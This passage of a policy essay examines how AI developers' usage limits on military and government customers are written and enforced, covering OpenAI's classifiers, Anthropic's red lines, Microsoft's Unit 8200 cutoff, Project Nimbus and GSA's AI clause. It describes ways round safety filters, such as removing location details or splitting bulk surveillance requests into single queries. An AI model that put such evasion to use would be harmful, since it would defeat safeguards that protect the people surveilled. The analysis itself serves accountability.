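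A developer without access to a deployment can ask how its model is being used, but Emil Michael gave one such question, from an Anthropic executive about Claude's use in an operation, as one of his reasons for treating the company as a risk. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

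Michael also said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call the company for approval, in real time, if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic would then have learned something about how the military used Claude, but only when the military chose to call.

OpenAI should be able to see much more, because it hosts the system itself. The company says its classifiers will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon stays within the red lines. On a classified network, however, only OpenAI staff with security clearances can review what the classifiers flag.

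The February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company to place engineers in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", where they help government staff install and use the model, according to The Intercept. These engineers would be well placed to notice misuse, but their job is to make the system work. Altman told employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions", as Tillipman recounts. An engineer who found a violation could raise it with cleared colleagues or an inspector general, but telling the public could mean disclosing classified information, which is a crime.

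Even an engineer who could read every prompt and response might not understand what the military was doing. According to Toh and Mullins, Palantir's Maven platform holds both data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web and the AI tools that turn the data into recommendations. A language model inside such a platform may summarize one batch of records while other software handles the other steps, and the developer's classifier can check only what reaches the model.

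### What a filter can block

OpenAI's technical controls are probably strongest against autonomous weapons. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, and it argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. A drone, for example, needs onboard software to keep working when an enemy jams its signals.

That argument covers a model that controls the weapon directly, but a model can also help from a distance. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology to direct drone swarms on a commander's orders. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes one successful entry that would use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. A person still gives the order in that design, so it needn't cross OpenAI's red line. But a similar connection could carry instructions that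 no person had given, and keeping the model in the cloud would do little to prevent that.

Surveillance is hard to block because a forbidden request can look like a permitted one. An analyst might ask the model to summarize where 500 phones have been. The phones could belong to arms smugglers in Karachi or protesters in Portland, and the analyst can remove the place names that would show which. A classifier that judges each request separately would also miss someone who asks about 10,000 people one at a time. To catch that, OpenAI would have to keep records of requests and look for patterns across them.

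A limit that protects only U.S. persons is especially difficult to build into a filter. Location data may show that someone sleeps in Chicago, but not whether that person has a green card. U.S. intelligence agencies usually deal with this uncertainty by presuming that someone known to be in the United States is a U.S. person, and that someone abroad is not, unless they have evidence to the contrary.

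A filter based on location could do the same, but it would protect a somewhat different group from the one in the contract. It would protect the engineer in Chicago and also the German student in Boston, whom OpenAI's clause probably leaves out, but it would miss the American in Berlin. If the analyst removed the locations, the filter couldn't identify anyone to protect.

A filter that ignored nationality would avoid this problem. It could flag every request to profile thousands of private individuals, wherever they lived. But it would also block much of the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to support or accept, so neither company is likely to set its filters that way for the Pentagon.

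### Refusals built into the model

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to rank targets for drone strikes. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they remain wherever it is deployed, including on networks the developer can't see.

Developers don't have to give military models the same training as their other models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing how it wants Claude to behave, which includes refusing to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the limits at issue in the Pentagon dispute were contractual and that the constitution played no part.

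Refusals in a military model also depend on the customer tolerating them. Each new Claude model has to pass tests with prompts that imitate real work, so the Pentagon would probably discover most refusals before deployment and could reject the model.

Built-in refusals have also become a legal liability for Anthropic. When the appeals court in Washington upheld one of the Pentagon's supply chain risk designations in September, the majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Military Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

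Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention give that fear some basis. But refusing one prompt is different from shutting down, and the Pentagon's own testing should catch a model that often refuses.

### Who controls the filter

Under its Pentagon deal, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios, citing The Information, contrasted this with OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* describes the agreement as requiring Google to help. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who criticized the terms, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

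A duty to adjust filters can be reasonable, and the Centers for Disease Control needed that kind of help. But the reported term does not limit the duty to correcting filters' mistakes. If the Pentagon can also ask Google to remove a filter that is working as intended, an official who objects to the filter can end the protection it provides.

OpenAI's position may be less secure than "full discretion" suggests. Its contract lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", and Tillipman asks which term prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use. The contract's "all lawful purposes" sentence also requires use to be consistent with "operational requirements" and with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are part of those protocols. The Pentagon could answer that they interfere with operational requirements. It could now add that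 Trump's June memorandum bars suppliers from being able to disable systems that troops depend on.

Altman seems to expect commercial pressure to matter more than the contract's wording. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's control therefore depends partly on having better models than its rivals. If another company's model does the same job with fewer refusals, the Pentagon can switch without disputing the contract.

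### The contract records released in September 2026

The records The Intercept obtained gave outsiders a first chance to check some of these claims, but the government redacted much of what would have helped. It blacked out all of the section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 amendment. That section might give OpenAI the right to monitor how the military uses its models, or it might describe how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI.

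None of the released Google or xAI papers has a comparable oversight section. Those companies may have no such arrangement, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks, which could contain an oversight section.

The most contentious document is an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on February 6 in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003. If they signed the text that the government later released, OpenAI promised a model that rarely refuses, then assured the public about three weeks later that it wasn't providing models with their "guardrails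 off".

OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson said the released document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract but hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, told the publication to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document wasn't the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase didn't appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

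OpenAI is probably right about its current contract. Its denial was specific, and the promised document would show if it were false. The denial is harder to accept for the February 6 version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The Pentagon's statement about active contracts also does not rule out an earlier contract that contained the phrase. The February 27 version has a section with the same heading, but its text is redacted.

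Even if the document was a draft, it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. The phrase could also describe a model that almost never refuses but runs behind separate classifiers. Such a model would be safe enough while OpenAI controlled the classifiers, but little would prevent misuse if OpenAI lost that control.

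The records also don't cover everything OpenAI does for the military. Poulson found a separate $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, whose commander has traditionally also led the NSA. That contract was active on March 2, when OpenAI announced that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. The contract doesn't contradict the announcement, because it is for training rather than surveillance and Cyber Command isn't formally an intelligence agency. But the limits OpenAI disclosed come from one agreement, and outsiders can't tell whether its other contracts contain them.

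### Whether technical control protects better than wording

Tillipman partly agrees with OpenAI that technical controls protect people better than a usage policy does. She thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it can stop a forbidden use as it happens. This is a strong argument for technical controls on uses that can't be undone, such as an air strike.

This argument is less convincing for the surveillance that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about. A filter can't reliably identify whose data it is checking or why an analyst wants it, but the analyst usually knows both. A clear prohibition can influence the analyst, or the military lawyer who reviews the programme, without anyone going to court. That depends on their good faith, but many officials follow rules that nobody is likely to enforce.

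Technical control also depends on the contract. OpenAI and Google may run similar classifiers, but according to the available accounts, OpenAI can decide what its classifiers block, while Google has to help change its own. OpenAI's safety stack would be a stronger safeguard if its contract said the stack takes precedence over "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's stricter wording on bulk data would have been more effective if the company had been able to check how the Pentagon used Claude.

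The government could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing the "System Oversight" section and the terms on disputes and termination. Readers could then see whether OpenAI may suspend access and whether the Pentagon can overrule its filters. Disclosing these terms should reveal little about military operations.

Audit rights would help outsiders check what they can't learn from the contract. Toh and Ayoub write that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from Congress, and they question whether the Pentagon itself has the data to monitor privately owned software. An independent auditor with a security clearance could inspect a sample of the logs. The auditor could also send test requests with both American and foreign records through OpenAI's classifiers, to measure how often the classifiers block what the contract forbids. Congress could receive the error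 rates without seeing the underlying intelligence.

The strongest evidence of whether usage limits can be enforced would come from a violation. No developer appears to have publicly accused the Pentagon of one, but that is only weak reassurance, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models and secrecy rules bind OpenAI's cleared staff. If a violation did become public, it would matter a great deal whether OpenAI had noticed it before a journalist did, and what the Pentagon had let the company do in response.

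## What happened when suppliers' terms were applied to people abroad

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli intelligence unit's access to its cloud because it had found evidence that the unit was using the cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians and don't mention nationality. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, called the cutoff the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

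A supplier can therefore enforce a usage limit on behalf of people who are citizens of neither its own country nor its customer's. It is much less clear that the Palestinians were any safer as a result. Google and Amazon had signed a contract with Israel that seems to prevent them from doing what Microsoft did.

### Unit 8200's store of phone calls

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA. On August 6, 2025, +972 Magazine, the Israeli outlet Local Call and The Guardian reported that the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

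Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of the whole population. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving to the cloud. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area for the unit within Azure. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

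Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the military plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for an excuse. Other sources said the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

A limit on domestic surveillance would probably not have covered any of this. If Microsoft's terms had protected Israeli citizens and residents the way OpenAI's contract protects U.S. persons, they would not have protected most of the people on the recordings.

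### How Microsoft learned of the use

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that the company and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company added that it can't see what customers do on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. That doesn't explain why the review missed the recordings, which the reporters said were on Microsoft's servers.

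A better explanation is that Microsoft doesn't open its customers' files. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), which announced the cut-off to employees, set out two principles: the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it respects its customers' privacy. Respecting customers' privacy makes the rule against mass surveillance hard to enforce when the customer is an army storing recordings of other people's phone calls.

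After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators examined only Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents. They found evidence that the ministry had used AI services and had stored data on Azure in the Netherlands. This evidence supported parts of the reporting and contradicted the Israeli military's statement, made after the article came out, that Microsoft had never worked with the military on storing or processing data.

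Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May. By August the reporters had told it which unit, country and kind of data to look at. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its promises to customers.

Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the audio files were. Microsoft replied that it had never known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. Both accounts could be true if staff in Israel guessed what the files were but headquarters never asked them.

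### What Microsoft stopped

Microsoft disabled certain ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith described the decision as a step to ensure compliance with the company's terms, but did not write that the ministry had broken them. According to Davies and Abraham, however, Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the terms by storing the recordings on Azure.

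Microsoft continued the rest of its relationship with the ministry. The final update to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, lists software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, among what it still provides. Microsoft also still works with the Israeli government on cybersecurity.

Unit 8200 probably lost very little. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, several weeks before the cut-off, and intelligence sources told Davies and Abraham that it planned to put them on AWS, Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and that the military's capabilities were undamaged. Those officials had a reason to play down the loss, but their account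 fits the reported move.

Microsoft's decision ended its own part in the surveillance, but probably not the surveillance itself. The decision came more than three years after the unit reportedly began using Azure for this purpose. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed it, and its secretary general wanted Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Covington's inquiry was narrower, and The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents of the military's data.

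Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more carefully before signing them, revisit its policies when circumstances change, and look at how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances. Staff can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel. This may be the most useful of these changes, since engineers who work with a military unit every day are more likely to notice misuse than headquarters staff who review invoices.

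### What Google and Amazon agreed to in Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won a joint contract worth $1.2 billion in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google has repeatedly said that this contract, Project Nimbus, is subject to its terms of service, which forbid uses that violate people's legal rights or can cause serious harm. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) describes Israeli contract documents and a Google lawyer's email that leave the company with much less control:

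- A set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" replaces the companies' standard terms.
- The government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue however it likes.
- For outside software sold through the Nimbus marketplace, suppliers can't impose any "permitted use" rules.
- The government can change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the rules on permitted use.

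The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) draws on an internal Google report from early 2021, before the company bid for the contract. In the report, Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its services, and noted that customers could use them for any reason that didn't violate the law applying to them. This is close to the "any lawful use" standard that the Pentagon wants, except that the law is Israel's. A Palestinian in Ramallah is then in much the same position as a German in Berlin under an American contract, because both depend on the law of a country where they can't vote.

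Business for Social Responsibility, a human-rights consultancy that Google had hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google went ahead with the project, from which it expected to earn as much as $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google's full range of cloud AI tools was available to Israel's defence ministry.

Google has repeatedly answered these reports by saying that it has been "very clear" about the contract and its governing policies. It also says the contract "is not directed at" sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That describes the contract's purpose but doesn't forbid anything. Google's later promise that its Pentagon model "is not intended for" mass domestic surveillance similarly states an intention without prohibiting the use.

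Israel may have accepted Google's acceptable use policy, as Google says, but Google would have difficulty using it to stop a surveillance programme. In a second internal report, the company treated the policy as a rule against harmful content such as computer viruses and sexual imagery. It also expected the government's requirements to prevail wherever they conflicted with its own terms.

Amazon has said less. EFF says that neither company gave a substantive answer when it asked them about their work for Israel, and that Amazon didn't acknowledge the request.

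Outsiders can't settle the question because the adjusted terms are unpublished and, according to the Israeli finance ministry, confidential. The best evidence on whether the companies could leave is an answer one of the ministry's lawyers gave reporters in 2021. Asked whether a supplier could ever cut off the government, the lawyer said that under the tender requirements "the answer is no". Google's second report was slightly less absolute and predicted a "limited ability" to leave a contract that Israel could extend for up to 23 years.

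Nimbus also makes it harder for other countries to intervene. Google must tell Israel about foreign legal demands for Israel's data and resist them. Israeli officials had a reason to want this because, according to +972 Magazine, the justice ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead courts to restrict cloud services to Israel. European courts could in principle protect a Palestinian whose calls are stored on a server in Europe, but a supplier bound by terms like these would have to resist the courts' demands.

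Microsoft wasn't part of Nimbus. It says it serves the defence ministry on the same standard commercial terms as any other customer. That is probably the main reason it could disable the ministry's subscriptions without first renegotiating a contract.

### From cloud storage to frontier models

Both cases mostly concern storage and general computing, but the AI services attached to them also mattered. According to an Associated Press report recounted by SecurityWeek, the Israeli military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it transcribed and translated. It then checked this intelligence against its own AI targeting systems. A frontier model could do much more of that work, such as summarizing each person's calls or picking out people who seem hostile.

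A developer's power to stop such work depends on where the model runs. OpenAI hosts its models for the Pentagon, so it could suspend access much as Microsoft did, provided its contract allows that. Anthropic hands its models over and can't switch them off. Even if a developer suspended access, an agency would keep any dossiers the model had already compiled.

Misuse of a model might be easier to detect than misuse of storage in one respect, because a developer can run classifiers on every request, while Microsoft refuses to read what its customers store. But misuse of a model leaves fewer traces in business records. Thousands of terabytes of audio from one military customer stand out on a bill, whereas heavy use of a language model could be mass surveillance or routine work such as translating maintenance manuals.

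Replacing a model may also be easier than replacing a cloud provider. Unit 8200 had to move an enormous archive and seems to have done so quickly. A government that already has access to several models can switch without moving an archive, although it would still need to test the replacement and adapt its software.

Microsoft's emergency support for Israel after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 suggests that a supplier can also enforce limits by reviewing each request. For a few weeks the company helped with efforts to rescue hostages, and it says it approved some requests and refused others. It could do this because it was giving special help beyond its normal contract. An army that uses a model thousands of times a day wouldn't accept case-by-case approval.

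### Agreements with Britain and Australia

Frontier developers have signed agreements with other governments too, but the best-known ones don't limit what those governments may do. In February 2025 Anthropic and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed to explore how AI could improve public services. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding" and contains no usage limits. It lists privacy among the principles for building new services. It refers throughout to "UK citizens", although foreign residents would use many of the same services.

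The memoranda that the UK signed with OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind that December aren't binding either, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment* and DSIT (2025). Nobody could enforce a limit that appeared only in a memorandum, whether it protected British citizens or everyone.

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, signed in April 2026, is similar. Anthropic commits to upholding Australia's "laws and values", and both sides may look for ways to ensure that Anthropic's models reflect democratic values. But the document has no usage limits and no legal effect (Australian Government 2026, closing paragraphs).

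Binding limits would have to come from the contracts under which governments use the models. After its memorandum with the UK, Anthropic won work on an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website. Anthropic says the assistant will begin by helping people find jobs and training. The people who most need protection there are jobseekers who type personal details into the assistant. Limits on foreign surveillance would matter far more in a contract with an intelligence agency.

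A government that buys a model on standard terms may be bound by a broader limit than the Pentagon accepted. For example, Anthropic's general ban on tracking people without consent would prohibit a British agency from using Claude to follow the person in Berlin, unless Anthropic granted an exception. The ban would apply even though no British memorandum mentions that person.

All four memoranda are with civilian departments, so they don't show what an allied defence ministry may do with a frontier model. Israel's contracts are better evidence about military customers, but they support opposite conclusions.

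### When a supplier will act for foreigners

One cut-off can't show which conditions are necessary, but it can be compared with Microsoft's first review and with Nimbus. Microsoft acted under terms that it had written for every customer and had not negotiated away. Israel negotiated with Google and Amazon through a tender whose terms the bidders had to accept. A broad ban on mass surveillance is therefore most likely to remain in force when a government buys a standard product, and least likely when a large military customer writes the contract.

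Public pressure alone didn't make Microsoft act. An engineer at the company interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May 2025, and 60 investors asked in July for a review of how it monitored customers who misuse AI. During those months Microsoft stood by its finding that nothing was wrong. It acted only after reporters produced specific evidence, although the earlier pressure may explain why it then took just seven weeks. A supplier's terms may therefore do less to protect people under surveillance by an agency whose staff don't talk to journalists.

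Microsoft could also afford the loss. In 2023 it expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small amount for a company of its size. It also kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military. Anthropic gave up much more by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

Israel also had less power over Microsoft than the US government has over an American supplier. It could switch to another supplier, but it couldn't bar Microsoft from American government contracts. Microsoft may be right that ICE wasn't using its cloud for mass surveillance, but the company has more to lose from a dispute with Washington than from one with Israel. The Israeli case is therefore weak evidence that an American developer would enforce a limit against the Pentagon to protect a German in Berlin.

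Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, thinks suppliers can be a valuable check on surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies. But he warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, governments may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Governments could also keep these suppliers and demand terms like those Israel obtained for Nimbus four years before Microsoft's cut-off.

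## Usage limits in civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, proposed contract terms for AI that resembled those Israel had obtained for Nimbus. The terms would have let civilian agencies use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's policies forbade. These agencies decide benefit claims, investigate suspects and deport immigrants, so most of the people affected live in the United States. GSA dropped the broadest terms after suppliers and civil-liberties groups objected, while the Pentagon kept demanding any lawful use.

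### Claude and federal law enforcement in 2025

The civilian dispute became public before the Pentagon's. Albergotti reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (2025) that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Two anonymous senior officials said the company wouldn't make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Its policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration agency ICE could use Claude. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work, so a contractor might have had no good substitute.

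The officials complained that Anthropic's terms were vague and worried that it enforced them selectively, based on politics. The complaint about vagueness was fair, because the policy didn't define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. The worry about politics has less support. Albergotti gives no example of Anthropic refusing the Trump administration something it had allowed another administration, and notes that the company's position was long-standing.

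Albergotti also thought traditional software was different, because an agency with Microsoft Office can use Excel to track weapons or pencils. That is true of a program on the agency's own computers but less true of a cloud service, which the vendor can cut off, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200 eight days after the article appeared.

The officials spoke of US citizens, but Anthropic's policy was broader. It prohibited tracking "a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. OpenAI prohibited the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Neither rule mentions citizenship, so both apply equally to citizens and non-citizens.

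Anthropic's rule requires consent from the person being tracked. A murder suspect is unlikely to give it, even if the police have a warrant, so the rule would block some police work that few people object to. Under OpenAI's rule, legal authority seems to be enough, so it adds little protection against an agency that stays within its powers. A rule that allowed tracking with a judge's warrant would avoid both problems, and would still stop an agency from using the model to follow people through location data bought without a warrant.

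### The March 2026 draft

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, about two months after Hegseth told the Pentagon in a memo to demand any lawful use of AI. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have overridden any conflicting policy or commercial agreement. The contractor would also have been responsible for the developer's compliance, so an integrator that sold Claude to an agency could have breached its contract because of Anthropic's policies.

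The draft also stated that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But GSA added that this didn't require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set during training. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but not to change a model that refused the same request because of its training, even though the system would still have refused, which the draft forbade.

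Four civil-liberties groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, pointed out this contradiction in their *Request for Comment* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' association, asked in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* whether developers would have to remove the safeguards from future models. It wanted GSA to exempt refusals needed for legal, security or safety reasons.

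A supplier would also have had trouble detecting misuse. The draft required "eyes off" handling of government data, so the supplier's staff could look at prompts and responses only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents. This would have protected a claimant's medical records from curious employees, but it would also have made it harder for them to notice that an agency was profiling claimants.

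Under the draft, an agency and a supplier could agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a developer with enough bargaining power might have restored some of its usage limits. Smaller suppliers would probably have had to accept the standard wording.

### Harmful uses that may be lawful

The most detailed objections concerned what an agency might lawfully do to people in the United States. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), imagined an agency that analyses the language and tone of people applying for disability benefits or welfare, then concentrates its denials on the applicants most likely to give up on an appeal. The group also described agencies mapping people's behaviour from public posts and monitoring federal employees for signs of disloyalty.

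Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that nothing in current law prohibits profiling applicants in this way. That claim is probably too strong, because federal law bans disability discrimination in government programmes, and applicants can challenge a denial. But an applicant who never learns about the profile can't easily challenge it, and the hypothetical agency would be choosing people unlikely to appeal.

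The group's argument about speed is more persuasive. Officials used to need months to carry out a legally doubtful policy across the government, which gave courts and Congress time to step in. With AI, an agency might end thousands of people's benefits before a judge has read the first complaint.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), civil rights groups proposed a list of banned uses that would include mass surveillance, discriminatory targeting, and automated denial of benefits without human review. They also wanted suppliers to be able to rule out uses for which the suppliers' own tests showed a model was unfit. Their claim here is narrower than Anthropic's because it rests on what the developer knows about its product rather than on the developer's view of what the government should do.

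The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also warned that the proposal could hold back the government's adoption of AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*. OpenAI had a stake because the clause would have overridden restrictions like those it had just negotiated with the Pentagon.

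### The clause GSA adopted

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. It removed the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). In August, PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence, and EPIC (2026) and its allies welcomed the removal of "all lawful purposes".

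GSA issued the clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) summarizes the changes since June and mentions no change to the scope of the licence, so the June wording on scope is probably still in place.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government may use the model for | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the order | Probably the same as in June |
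| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed | Probably the same as in June |
| Conflict with the supplier's commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the model neutral | Supplier must ensure neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

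The narrower licence gives people some protection against an agency using a model for a new purpose. If the Social Security Administration buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, it can't rely on that order to search the conversations for people to deport. But agencies write their own orders, so if ICE buys a system to locate people it wants to deport, the licence covers that use.

What happens to a usage policy like Anthropic's is less clear. The June licence covered only the commercially available features described in the contract and its documentation. Anthropic could argue that tracking people without their consent was never one of those features. An agency could reply that its order calls for tracking and that the clause overrides any conflicting commercial agreement. The supplier would be safer writing the limit into the order.

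The clause protects people's data from the supplier more than it protects people from the agency. Contractors can't use government data to train their models unless the contract expressly allows it, and they have to delete the data when the contract ends. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, they also have to give the agency a means of human oversight and a summary of the steps the system records. An agency can use these to catch a mistaken denial of benefits, but the published accounts don't mention any requirement to show the record to the claimant.

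Critics still object to parts of the rule. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that EFF's legal director was uneasy about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean almost anything. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Contractors must also disclose whether they have modified a model to comply with foreign requirements. The civil rights groups had warned that a similar requirement in the March draft might lead companies to remove protections they had added to comply with European law.

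GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that stays in force until the agency rescinds it or adopts it through formal rulemaking. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the rulemaking will include another round of public comment, but GSA has set no dates. In the meantime, GSA must use the clause in new solicitations that meet its conditions, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

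### What the budget office requires of agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for the agencies themselves. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, make sure a person can intervene, and give people a way to appeal decisions that affect them.

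A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them meet these requirements. It also directs them to avoid dependence on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025, OMB added guidance on political neutrality that requires more documentation from suppliers, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

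The safeguards in M-25-21 depend on what the AI is used for, and its definition of high-impact AI contains no citizenship test. If an agency used a model to decide applications for a benefit, a green-card holder should have the same chance to appeal as a citizen. The Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure similarly protects noncitizens, even those in the country unlawfully, as the Supreme Court held in *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976). But the court also let Congress restrict a medical benefit to citizens and certain permanent residents, and a fair hearing doesn't help someone whom the law excludes from a benefit.

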